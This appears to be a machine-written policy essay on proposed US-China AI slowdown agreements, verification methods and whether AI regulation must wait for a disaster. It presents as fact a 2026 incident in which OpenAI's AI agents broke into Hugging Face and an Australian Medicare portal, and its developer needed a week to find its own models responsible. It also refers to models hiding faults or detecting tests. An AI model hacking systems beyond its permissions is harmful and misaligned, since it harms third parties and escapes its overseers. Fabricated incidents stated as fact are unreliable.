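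Amodei wants export controls to lengthen the US lead over China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he used his September essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told senators that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

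But chip controls do little to stop rivals from copying models. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself warned in July that Chinese rivals were closing the gap quickly through unauthorized distillation. So the controls would have to come with better protection of the models, and even then they probably couldn't stretch a lead of a few months into two years.

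Lifland thinks even two years would not be enough, which is why he wants an agreement with China. Kokotajlo also expects safety research to take longer, partly because a capable, misaligned model might hide its faults until it was too late to correct them, so developers can't rely on finding and fixing each problem in testing. He adds that they may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design. He isn't sure that even a decade would be enough if humans did all the research.

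The disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard alignment is, which nobody has a good way to measure. This disagreement has led the two sides to differ on who should move first. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Kokotajlo would regulate American companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

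Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate that an American pause that China ignored might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Giving up that lead seems acceptable as an opening offer, but a pause that short would achieve little as a substitute for a deal if Lifland is right about how much time is needed.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

Kokotajlo and five co-authors published the most detailed plan for a US-China slowdown in July 2026, as a year-by-year scenario. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says that American leaders make only good decisions in it, while other countries behave as they naturally would, which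 includes trying to thwart the United States when they have a reason to.

The main steps are:

1. The two countries declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world pauses new training runs while they negotiate.
2. They move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centers that each other's auditors can inspect.
3. In the early 2030s, companies train more capable models again, under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time.
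4. In the mid-2030s, everyone stops at models about as capable as the best human experts, and uses them to work on alignment. If that work fails, the pause can continue indefinitely.
5. Around 2040, once they are very sure that the models are aligned, governments give them the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons, and later let them build superintelligence.

Companies would have to publish "everything but the model weights", Kokotajlo says in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. That would include how they train their models and what values they train into them, but not their customers' conversations. The weights would stay secret because a hidden project could use them to catch up, and anyone who has a model's weights can easily remove its safeguards.

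Computing power would keep growing, but under a cap. *Plan A by AI 2040* describes a limit of fourfold growth a year in the production of both chips and robots. This limit is very loose, and the plan would not feel slow to most people. In its scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037.

The new hardware would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous, because the race would resume with perhaps 10 to 100 times as much computing power. To reduce this danger, the scenario puts China's new data centers in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal failed, each country would try to seize the other's data centers near its border, and the owner would destroy the chips before they could be taken. It's hard to imagine either government agreeing to this. *A short summary of AI 2040* reports that Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's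 authors, considers building the data centers a good idea only if the destruction is reliable, the verification works, and rapid growth brings large benefits.

The team gives three reasons against stopping for fifty years. Arms control treaties tend to collapse, as New START did when it expired in 2026. A hidden project would have more time to succeed. And better algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary university computers, which nobody could monitor.

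Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if the plan happens, and defends it only as better than the alternatives.

China would have a reason to sign because it is losing, and an enforced tie would be an improvement. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that access to American algorithms and time to catch up make Plan A attractive to Beijing but would make it unacceptable to Washington. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment, and the Baruch Plan had a similar problem. To accept Plan A, Washington would probably have to fear losing control of AI more than losing its lead, and Bessent's remarks suggest that it is far from that point.

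If the talks fail and China seems determined to race whatever happens, the team's fallback is Plan B. The United States would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China", while looking for ways to slow China down. Export controls would matter most here, since there would be no inspectors. The government would also need to know how far behind China is, because if it overestimated Chinese progress, it would return to a full race.

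### A stricter draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, presents the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed agreement. It would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in nearly every other country, because a halt in those two countries alone might last only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

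The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. By 2025, companies had already released some models that exceeded the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is roughly realistic, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the strict limit but only a week to reach the lower limit. The rule would therefore stop a secret frontier model more reliably than a secret small one.

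A limit on operations gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that now takes about 8 × 10²⁵. The draft therefore also bans research that leads toward superintelligence, but exempts narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Countries would monitor the researchers, perhaps tens of thousands of people, through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

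| | Plan A | The institute's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Pauses, then resumes under a rising ceiling | Banned above 10²⁴ operations |
| **AI research** | Companies publish it | Banned if it leads toward superintelligence |
| **Chips** | Production grows up to fourfold a year | Allowed under monitoring |
| **Duration** | Superintelligence around 2040 | Until it is safe, possibly decades |

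The plans treat research in opposite ways. One reader of the Plan A announcement objected that publishing all research would help someone find an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. Another replied that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it without the other noticing. Both dangers are real, and it's not obvious which is worse.

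Kokotajlo's team takes the stricter approach seriously and calls it Plan S. Which plan is better depends largely on how long a deal would last, and on whether more capable models would help with safety research. Someone who expects the treaty to hold and distrusts the models should prefer the stricter draft. The draft acknowledges that it would give up the American lead and many of AI's benefits, that governments could abuse its monitoring powers, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

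### Counting chips

Verification has to establish that the declared data centers are doing only what the agreement allows and that there are no undeclared ones. Counting chips is a way to check for undeclared data centers.

Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could compare production records with sales records and follow each shipment to a data center. To find older chips, they would also use satellite images and data on electricity consumption. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips this way.

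This would expose a large secret data center or a diverted shipment, but not a small, scattered stock. For every million chips, 15,000 would still be missing. If these ran together at the speed assumed above, they could pass the institute's strict limit in less than a day. They are less of a threat under Plan A, because a hidden project would have to overtake legal projects that keep advancing. The team thinks this would take more than a decade, and AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10 percent chance of victory. A reader objected that China would gain from signing and cheating even if the secret project failed, because the deal would have slowed the United States. That makes cheating more tempting, although the deal would have slowed China's own companies too.

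Chips could also use a secret key stored inside them to report their approximate location, but someone who extracted the key could fake the location. Either way, counting the chips reveals production figures, customers and the sites of data centers, some of them military, much as inspections in 1946 would have shown the Americans where to bomb.

### Monitoring data centers

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. They could have the operator record what its chips computed, then rerun a random sample of that work on a computer they trust. If the results differ, the record is false. This would catch a large training run disguised as ordinary customer requests.

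Monitoring of chips would miss ideas that researchers develop with little computing power. A government might also defeat the monitoring equipment by extracting its keys, or by using lasers to alter what a chip records. The technology would take one or two years to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten, and Kokotajlo expects it to add at most 1 percent to the cost of a new data center. Until the technology is ready, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips.

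Rerunning a company's work could expose its algorithms and its customers' data, unless inspectors used a sealed machine that reported only whether the results matched.

### Inspecting whole laboratories

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments don't need to wait for new technology to agree on a slowdown. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's AI companies, where they could read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs but not change anything. They could also question employees and use AI to search the files.

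Inspectors with this much access could enforce rules that chip monitoring can't, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research unsupervised or a ban on training models in particular skills. They could also notice when a company labels capabilities research as safety work.

They would miss any laboratory nobody had told them about, so they would still need an accurate count of chips. They might also fail to understand what they saw, as OpenAI's own staff did before the attack on Hugging Face.

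This method would reveal the most secrets of the three, because a rival government would learn almost everything about how a company builds its models. AI Frontiers argues that states can already steal most of this through spies, hackers and employees who change jobs. That is probably true of some secrets, but a government that expects leaks may still refuse to hand over the rest. The article also points out that Russian and American inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. However, reading a company's code might teach an inspector how to build its models, a risk that counting warheads doesn't carry.

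Whole-laboratory inspection therefore suits a deal like Plan A, in which companies publish their research anyway. Amodei wants a slowdown that preserves the American lead, and this kind of inspection would undermine that by showing China how the leading models work.

### China's answer

In his September essay, Amodei warned that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the United States and the world. China's Foreign Ministry responded two days later (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The ministry stressed cooperation and rejected fearmongering, confrontation and cutthroat competition (ChinaTechNews, *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI*, 2026). Stan quotes China's commerce ministry as calling the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI".

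The description of pacing as a "Cold War tactic" comes from a headline. An editorial in the *Global Times*, a state-backed newspaper, had used the phrase "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). A separate Global Times article, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which the People's Daily website republished, attributed Amodei's position to competition. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese researcher cited in the newspaper's coverage, pointed out that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict its access to chips and widen the American lead.

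Xiang has a point, because an offer to cooperate is hard to believe when it comes with a plan to keep the other side behind. But he objects more to the export controls than to slowing down, so his complaint doesn't show how Beijing would respond to an offer that limited both countries equally. State media also have their own reasons to portray the essay as hostile. None of these statements includes consent to foreign inspectors in Chinese laboratories, which any of the agreements above would need.

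As part of the agreement, the United States could offer to relax export controls on chips that go to inspected data centers. The coalition could keep the controls against countries that refused to join, as Scher and colleagues propose. Tightening the controls now would give the United States more to offer later, but it would also encourage smuggling, and inspectors would have the most trouble finding smuggled chips.

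### The hotline

The two governments have begun to talk about smaller steps. At a summit in Beijing in May, they discussed a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Bessent thought China was interested because the United States was ahead.

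During Xi Jinping's visit in September, the United States and China reportedly agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. If so, they probably agreed only in principle, because US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still said in early October that the United States would propose an incident warning system (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). In November he described a dialogue in which the two countries would exchange methods for testing models before release and communicate about serious incidents. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

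A hotline could still prevent a disaster. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake it for a military attack, and a quick explanation could stop it from retaliating. But American officials could explain the break-in only if they knew what had caused it, and OpenAI took about a week after the Hugging Face break-in to work out that its own models were responsible. A hotline therefore depends on developers monitoring their models and reporting problems to the government at once.

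The talks might also lead to a larger agreement. Scher and colleagues would introduce theirs in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and exchanging testing methods would fit that first stage. Kokotajlo compares what he wants to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when officials who did not trust each other stayed in constant contact to plan a shared effort. For now, Bessent presents the talks as a way to avoid misunderstandings while the race continues.

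## Does regulation need a disaster first?

The talks between Washington and Beijing have produced no binding limit on AI development, and some people close to the race think only an accident will bring one. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, says the head of an AI company, whom he doesn't name, expects no effective government intervention until there is a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" (quoted in Gardels, *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*). The executive regards that as the best case, because the alternative is a much bigger catastrophe later, perhaps an irreversible one. Russell gave NDTV much the same account. He called governments' inaction "a total dereliction of duty", according to Fortune (2026).

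The remark is second-hand, and the belief is convenient for someone in that job because it gives them a reason not to lobby hard for rules they think can't pass yet. But the idea is common. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars of regulation routinely say new laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. A list of famous laws exaggerates this pattern because it omits disasters that led to no new laws, as well as laws that passed without a disaster.

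### How events change policy

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984, as part of a theory of how issues reach a government's agenda. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, summarize it. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently:

- **Problems:** the many issues competing for officials' attention.
- **Policies:** the proposals that experts and advocates have ready.
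- **Politics:** who is in office, what interest groups want, and what officials think the public wants.

A window for change opens when someone can attach a ready proposal to a pressing problem while the politics are favorable. Statistics or a disaster can draw attention to a problem. The window usually closes fairly soon.

Thomas Birkland, one of DeLeo's co-authors, made the idea precise enough to test. He defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and that affects a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time. He calls such events "potential" because nobody can predict how much attention they will get.

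The attack on Hugging Face fits this definition well. AI's growing ability to build its successors, known as recursive self-improvement, does not, because it has no date, no place and no victims so far. It looks more like COVID-19, which DeLeo and colleagues argue was not a classic focusing event because experts had expected a pandemic and it spread everywhere over many months. Problems like this usually reach the agenda through statistics, which can have almost the same effect as a disaster if they accumulate fast enough. The theory therefore suggests that governments will regulate hacking by AI sooner than recursive self-improvement. The June executive order, under which models are tested only for hacking, is an early sign of this.

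Public attention often doesn't lead to new laws. School shootings in the United States get enormous coverage but seldom change the law, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. By contrast, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research showing that a single event usually isn't enough, and that opportunities to change policy tend to come after several events have exposed the same problem.

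In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) concludes that an event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend but can't create new policies by itself. Supporters of change try to attach their proposal to the event quickly, while opponents try to delay until people start thinking about the costs. Birkland has looked for an event's effects over the following two years. By that standard, no one can judge the Hugging Face attack's effect on American law until July 2028.

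### Two drug disasters and two waiting bills

American drug law is one of the best cases for the executive's claim. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) records that the company tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, which the law did not require. The company sent out 633 shipments. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* (1995) counts 105 patient deaths.

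The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered most of the medicine, but it could seize the product only because it was misbranded. The name "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA could not legally have seized it.

Congress had been considering a new drug law since 1933. USP, which sets quality standards for medicines, says the legislation was deadlocked until the deaths. Ballentine gives a slightly different account, in which Congress had settled most of the arguments by 1937 but had stalled. If she is right, the deaths may have affected when the law passed more than whether it passed. They also led Congress to add a requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it. President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938.

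The new law still let a company start selling a drug if the FDA didn't act within 60 days, according to the agency's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in other countries were giving to pregnant women for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve it because the safety data were inadequate. The drug caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide but only 17 known cases in the United States, where the company had given it to about 20,000 patients in loosely supervised trials.

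Again, a bill was already before Congress. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, mainly about high prices and misleading advertising. Tantibanchachai reports in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* that Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide in July 1962 to revive his bill, which was losing momentum. That October, Congress unanimously passed a revised version. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, patients in trials had to give informed consent, and nobody could sell a new drug until the FDA had explicitly approved it.

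Kefauver's bill became law, but not in the form he had wanted. *Orphans in the Market* notes that Congress removed most of the provisions meant to increase price competition. The requirement to prove that drugs were effective also had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. So having a bill ready helps, but the disaster influences which parts of it survive. A big AI hacking incident may lead to a law on hacking rather than the compute cap some people hope for. The AI Kill Switch Act was also drafted before there was an opportunity to pass it, and it has not passed yet.

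The thalidomide case also counts against the claim in one respect. Americans had suffered relatively little, partly because Kelsey was using powers that Congress had created after 1937, and they tightened their law largely because of harm in other countries. An AI disaster in one country could therefore lead to rules in another, if the second country had a proposal ready.

### Amodei's comparison with aircraft

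In his June 2026 essay, Amodei asked Congress to act before any such disaster. He compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Testers would check each model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release.

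He said he hadn't asked for this earlier because in 2023 and 2024 he could see that dangers were coming but not exactly what form they would take, so a detailed law might have missed the worst ones. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic had seen the same problem in its own safety policy, where 95 percent of the compliance work can go to requirements that turn out to matter very little. The company therefore supported laws that made developers disclose information. He changed his mind largely because of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which demonstrated danger without causing a disaster.

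Aviation is a slightly awkward example for this argument. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, points out that the FAA learns from a deep investigation of every crash and keeps fatal accidents below one per 20 million flight hours. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually can't trace the cause and retrains the model until the behavior becomes rare. Congress could fairly easily give an AI regulator the power to take a model out of service, but not the engineering knowledge that makes the power to ground planes useful.

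However, aviation offers a counterexample to the executive's claim. Congress first required federal certification of aircraft in 1926, largely because the industry wanted it. Industry leaders thought passengers wouldn't trust airplanes without federal safety standards. AI companies have less reason to think this way, since more than a billion people already use their products. Amodei himself accepts that the comparison may not last, because later models might be more like weapons-grade nuclear material than airplanes.

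### AI laws that came without a catastrophe

Several governments have passed binding AI laws, and none of them waited for a catastrophe. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's success drew their attention. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

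In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to have a safety plan and a way to shut the model down before they began training it. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or using such a model for anything except training and testing. That would have covered much of the internal use that the Hugging Face attack later showed to be dangerous. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Amodei also had mixed feelings about the bill. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure.

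New York followed a similar path with its RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored in the State Assembly. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. Illinois went further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

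| Law | Main requirements | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Yes, within the EU |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Safety plan and shutdown ability before training, outside audits | Yes, by going to court |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
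| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | Disclosure similar to California's, plus yearly audits from 2028 | No |

None of these laws limits how fast a company may develop AI, and most of the penalties are small. The RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. A penalty that small would probably not deter any developer in the race game.

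The executive's claim is therefore wrong as stated, because binding rules have arrived without a disaster. But a narrower version has held so far in the United States. State legislators have required companies to disclose their plans and, in Illinois, to submit to audits, but their two attempts to ban unreasonably dangerous releases failed to become law. The EU did give officials the power to withdraw a model, but none of the four leading developers is European, so European politicians had less to lose. Disclosure laws can still help prepare for stricter ones. In Kingdon's theory, a proposal must be ready when a window opens, and incident reports would help legislators write a better one.

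### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia is a second test, because its government reacted to an incident that did little direct harm. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI told the government in September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

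On November 10, about seven weeks after the breach became news, Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator. It would enforce legislated standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). Information Age reported that the government also planned "significant penalties".

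These are plans, not laws, and some are less definite than the headlines suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the official review, which recommended that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, but the Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents mandatory reporting as settled. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, including one to look at making it a crime to fail to prevent such an incident. It did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders can't judge how well the recommendations address what went wrong.

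Albanese also wanted stronger AI safeguards before he knew about the breach. In *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, Pearlman (2026) treats the incident as support for a campaign already under way. Birkland expects a focusing event to speed up a trend in this way.

The same company's agents also caused trouble in the United States. The Hugging Face attack there was at least as serious, yet the US federal government passed no law in response. In Kingdon's terms, both countries had a similar problem and existing proposals, but the politics differed. Albanese already favored regulation, while Trump opposed it. The agent had also entered one of the Australian government's own websites, which probably mattered too.

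Australia could act quickly partly because no leading developer is based there, so strict rules would cost its economy little. Those rules would also have limited reach, because a company could withdraw its models from a market of fewer than 30 million people and keep training them in the United States. Australia's response is good evidence that a small incident can lead to public oversight, but weaker evidence that it could do so in a country where the companies are racing.

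### Polls before and after the summer of 2026

Most Americans did not need a disaster to become worried about AI. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned changed as follows:

| Date of survey | More concerned than excited | Sample |
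|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | 11,004 |
| Summer 2023 | 52% | 11,201 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 5,023 |

Concern jumped 14 points in the months after ChatGPT's release, without any accident, and then stayed at about the same level for two years.

Americans also supported rules well before the Hugging Face attack. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Because Gallup mentioned that rules could slow development, this result is more informative than one from a question that mentions only the benefits of regulation.

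A pollster would have to repeat one of these questions with the same wording to find out whether the summer of 2026 changed people's minds. The poll that Representative Lieu's office cites can't be compared with either, because it is about an off switch, which people can want whether or not they want to slow AI down. Amodei was already describing a "remarkable public backlash" against unregulated AI in June, a month before the attack.

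Lack of public support is therefore a poor explanation for Congress's inaction. People can favor a rule for years without it affecting how they vote, and until it does, legislators have little reason to hurry. A disaster could make AI a more urgent issue for voters even if it didn't change whether they support regulation.

### Why a warning shot may fail

Nate Soares expected very little from warning shots, and in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) he treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a practice run for AI. In early 2021 he had urged people in his circle to push for a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. A ban should have been much easier to achieve than restrictions on AI, because a pandemic had just killed millions of people and only a few researchers wanted to do such work, often with public money.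 By October 2022, he wrote, the campaign had achieved "approximately nothing".

His critics thought he was drawing too much from one example. Commenting on the LessWrong version of Soares's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote that a government can handle one problem well and an easier one badly. Other readers listed successes, including the repairs that prevented computer failures in 2000, the American program to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, and the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. However, one of them recalled a researcher's finding that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them", which supports Soares because a great many people want AI.

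Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, hoped a warning shot would change developers' behavior even if it didn't change governments'. The events of 2026 partly support him, since OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack while Congress passed nothing. Thomas Larsen, another commenter, had predicted that a warning shot would lead OpenAI to shift most of its resources to alignment research, but the actual shift was much smaller.

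Eli Lifland estimated the value of warning shots by multiplying four probabilities. He gave a 75 percent chance that at least one would happen, a 50 percent chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, a 35 percent chance that they could get it adopted, and a 5 percent chance that it would then turn a disastrous future into a good one. The product is about 0.66 percent. It is low mainly because he doubts that even a good plan would work, though he called the 5 percent figure a quick guess. If that figure were 50 percent, the product would be about 6.6 percent.

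A warning could be wasted in several ways. For example, people may dispute what happened. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because the same event can look like a warning to one person and a minor bug to another. People could see the Hugging Face attack either way.

People may also get used to bad news. If Anyone Builds It recalls that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. When models did such things in lab tests, most people paid little attention. Australia's strong reaction to the Medicare breach, two months after the Hugging Face attack, is some evidence against this. But OpenAI had published reports of 19 incidents by mid-October, and a fiftieth would probably get less attention.

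People may also learn the wrong lesson from a disaster. If a terrorist used an AI model to start a pandemic, its developer could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Treasury Secretary Bessent similarly responded to the summer's incidents by saying that staying ahead of China mattered more. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the invasion of Iraq as an extreme example of a response aimed at the wrong target. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, and the attacks of September 11, 2001, gave them an excuse, although the attackers had been based mainly in Afghanistan.

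In the worst case, the first clear disaster is too big to recover from. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any survivable disaster would have to come from a weaker model. This assumes that the dangerous period begins fairly suddenly. OpenAI's agents broke into another company but were careless enough to get caught, so there is at least some time for useful warnings. But that time may be short. Congress took five years to pass the 1938 drug law, and some AI executives expect to automate AI research sooner than that. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which considers pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks on infrastructure, finds it quite plausible that no warning shot will lead to an adequate response.

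Even if the executive's prediction is right, it is a poor reason to wait. Many disasters lead to no new regulation, and when a law does follow, it comes too late for the people who died.

### Rules written in a hurry

A disaster can also produce a bad law. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the drug rules of 1938 and 1962 "crisis-driven regulatory panic", because they made animal testing the standard way to establish safety. Thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice, the animals that laboratories use most, so a company could have tested the drug on them, found no birth defects, and sold it to pregnant women. AI tests written soon after a disaster could also miss serious dangers, especially if a misaligned model can tell when someone is testing it.

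The 1962 law also had a downside. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the law and 15.7 a year in the decade after. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, since companies now had to prove that their products worked, so the drop overstates what patients lost. But critics of the law rightly say that people can also die waiting for a good drug, and a similar AI law could delay medical research.

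Repressive rules are a bigger danger than inefficient ones. After an AI disaster, a frightened government might take direct command of the most powerful models or use them to watch its own citizens, and justify both as safety measures. Amodei worries that surveillance AI could infer intimate details of every citizen's life from information the government can already buy. He wants Congress to close that loophole and to guarantee that anyone facing government action can use AI as capable as the government's. Legislators would find it much easier to pass such protections now than in the weeks after an attack.

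This can happen quickly. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which expanded government surveillance, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. As a precaution, Congress set 16 of its provisions to expire, but it made 14 of them permanent in 2006.
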